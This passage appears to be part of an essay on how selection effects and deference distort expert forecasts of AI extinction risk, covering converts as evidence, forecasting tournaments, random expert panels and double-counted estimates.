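A convert seems more trustworthy than someone who always held the same view, and this is partly right. Consider two experts who now put a claim at 60%. One started at 60% and learned nothing that moved her. The other started at 10%, so his evidence had a likelihood ratio of 13.5, enough to move a reader from 20% to 77%. But a believer who went from 60% to 95% has seen about equally strong evidence. The convert's change of mind is more useful to us because it shows roughly where he started, which a lifelong believer's testimony doesn't.

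In the philosophy dissertation *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) sets two conditions for giving an expert's change of mind extra weight. The change should appear to rest on evidence, and the expert should show no sign of a bias that would explain it. If both hold, he argues, a layperson should sometimes follow the convert even against the consensus. He gives as a good example the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted global warming until his own team's analysis of temperature records persuaded him.

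Bennington's doubtful example is Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has argued that a piece of an alien spacecraft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb has accepted ridicule for his views, which might mean he has good evidence. But unusual claims also bring fame, and Bennington thinks a wish for attention could be a reason to discount Loeb's testimony. Bennington also admits it isn't clear how much Loeb changed his mind, if at all.

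Publicity creates a further problem even if every convert is sincere. Suppose 12% of doubters who study a claim come to accept it if it is true, and 6% do so if it is false. If we pick one doubter in advance and she converts, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of the claim. A journalist who goes through 100 doubters looking for a convert will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, and has a 99.8% chance of finding one if it is false. The resulting profile is therefore almost no evidence for the claim, even if it features the same person.

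To use people who changed their minds as evidence, a reader needs to know how many moved each way and how many studied the subject without changing their view. De Cruz collected such figures for philosophers of religion, but nobody has done so for AI safety researchers. Geoffrey Hinton's alarm is much better known than Alex Turner's turn against standard arguments for extinction risk that his own theorems had helped to support.

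Failing that, a reader can ask what changed the convert's mind and whether other people can check it. Hinton was moved by large language models, which everyone can now try, so his conversion is extra evidence mainly because he understands how they work. Lawrence Lidsky's criticism of fusion deserves more weight than most because reactors were his specialty, the criticism did some harm to his career, and his reasons were specific enough for Weston Stacey to answer them point by point and partly concede. The Weinersmiths' reversal on space settlement did them less harm, and they had a book to sell, but readers can judge their arguments about pregnancy and sealed habitats whatever their motives.

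Readers should also read the convert's own account. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures, the group behind a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, says that press reports about its revised forecasts contained substantial errors. One report, in the *Guardian*, was headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

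### Questions with quick answers

Selection distorts expert opinion least where events soon correct mistaken beliefs. A reader can break a large question into parts, trust the experts on the parts where they have direct knowledge and a track record, and be more careful with the rest.

Astral Codex Ten points out that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave similar answers wherever good historical data existed. Both groups extrapolated from the World Health Organization's past declarations of emergency, and they broadly agreed about global warming. Experts put the chance of a major natural pandemic at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. The two groups also barely differed on three questions about AI test scores in 2030. The eightfold gap was on human extinction, where there was no past record to correct either group.

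Both groups in the 2023 project thought AI would very probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, the concerned group's final estimates imply about a 23% chance of catastrophe once the AI exists, and the skeptics' imply about 0.13%. Dividing medians gives only approximate figures, but nearly all of the disagreement is clearly about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe, so that is the judgment that needs correcting for selection.

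This method is difficult because its second step gets no quick feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls existential risk a domain of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", meaning that nobody knows which short-run events are good signs of the long-run outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, adds that skill on short-run questions may not carry over to AGI, which nobody has a record of predicting. The tournament's organisers plan to measure how accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050 is related, but that will take decades.

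Results on short-term forecasts can still help a reader decide whom to stop trusting. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate so far, so their records don't yet give a reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

### Panels of people who were not interested

The most direct remedy is to inform people who did not choose the subject. Organisers would draw names at random from a broad group, such as all university scientists, and pay enough that people with no interest in AI accept. They would record the participants' estimates, give them several weeks to study the best material from both sides, and then ask for their estimates again.

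A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested something similar, adding a third group of university staff and doctoral students who work on unrelated topics. He thought the experts who joined the 2022 tournament might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, since it is unusual for a busy academic to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers. He expected volunteers from other fields to share this trait. If he is right, a panel recruited by open invitation would have much the same bias as the experts, and only high pay or persistent recruiting could reduce it.

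Paying 100 people $100 an hour for 80 hours would cost $800,000, nearly six times what AI Impacts paid the respondents to its 2023 survey. Dropouts can also reintroduce selection. If a random panel has 20 believers and 80 doubters, and 30% of the believers and 56% of the doubters drop out, believers rise from 20% to 29% of the panel.

Recruiting more widely within the professions is cheaper, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. But, as with LEAP, the people who accept are likely to be already interested in AI. They will also rely on reading material written mostly by people already in the field.

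### When a discount throws evidence away

Correcting for selection can go wrong if the early believers were right for good reasons. If the 200 believers in the example were confident because of sound early evidence, an informed reader should end at 75%. If they were confident because of temperament, a reader who starts at 10% should end at 18%. Someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely should settle at about 47%. Readers should therefore ask believers what first persuaded them and judge that evidence directly.

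A commenter on *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* objected that differences in evidence due to luck would disappear among rational people. He cited Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who share the same starting beliefs, and know each other's current ones, cannot keep disagreeing. Emrik replied that this would require everyone to share every belief faster than new evidence arrives. Real experts share beliefs much more slowly, but the theorem still suggests that they should explain their evidence before anyone discounts their conclusions.

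In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Early evidence about AI alone would hardly make anyone more afraid of nuclear war, so part of the spread in estimates may reflect temperament, meaning a general sense of how dangerous the world is. That part could also come from participants having read a single persuasive book about all these risks.

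Where a belief came from doesn't make it false. AI Impacts says its own selection argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment rather than on an explicit procedure others can verify. If a computer has checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it doesn't matter that the proof's author works for an AI company.

Few arguments about AI risk can be judged without trusting the person who makes them. As Emrik pointed out in the discussion of Clarke's post, someone who hears that AGI is ten years away for certain technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded her when she mostly trusts the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. Reading the arguments is better than counting how many experts hold each view, but it does not remove the selection effect.

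### The person making the correction

Outsiders are not a neutral standard. The public includes people who dislike technology and people who have never thought about AI, and a skeptical economist chose her subject too. Whoever corrects the experts also has to choose the population to weight them to. This choice can determine the answer, so someone who wants a low number can pick a population that gives it. In the invented field, the reweighted average is 21% if 5% of the wider population are believers, 29.5% if 20% are, and 47% if half are.

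People are also more likely to notice selection among experts they disagree with. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, described "anti-deference" in the AI safety community. If Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, members may expect AGI even sooner. They may also ignore whole fields that have few links to the community, such as intelligence research and the history of technology. Readers can limit this bias by deciding how much to discount an expert's estimate before they see it, and by applying the same rule to experts on both sides.

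### Correcting the same opinion twice

An expert who knows about selection may already have corrected for it. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the tournament's results, which gave far lower figures. He found the skeptics' reported arguments unconvincing but thought it would be hypocritical to ignore so many qualified people, so he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. Going from 33% to 20% halves the odds. A reader who sees only the 20% might halve the odds again to allow for Alexander's links to the AI risk community. That would give 11% and make the same correction twice. Alexander considers acting on the corrected figure while keeping his original one, so that other people don't count his deference as new evidence.

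Estimates can also be double-counted when they share a source. Clarke suspects that most of what people in effective altruism say about timelines comes from about ten sources. If a listener hears ten friends repeat one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and treats each as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1,024 and goes from 20% to 99.6%, when she should have gone to only 33%. One commenter recalled asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they expected a certain AI milestone soon. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and when he asked a couple of those people, they traced it to Demis Hassabis. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the forecasts should have been counted as one.

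Company forecasts can mislead in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the firms spending the most on AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending is not independent confirmation of those claims.

Clarke advises people who give a timeline to also say how they arrived at it and whom they are deferring to. Someone might explain that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, or that she trusts Cotra because Cotra has thought about the question the most. Saying "I don't know whom to trust" is also useful. Listeners should ask the same of anyone who gives a date, because a bare "2040" could come from ten years of research or from one conversation at a party.
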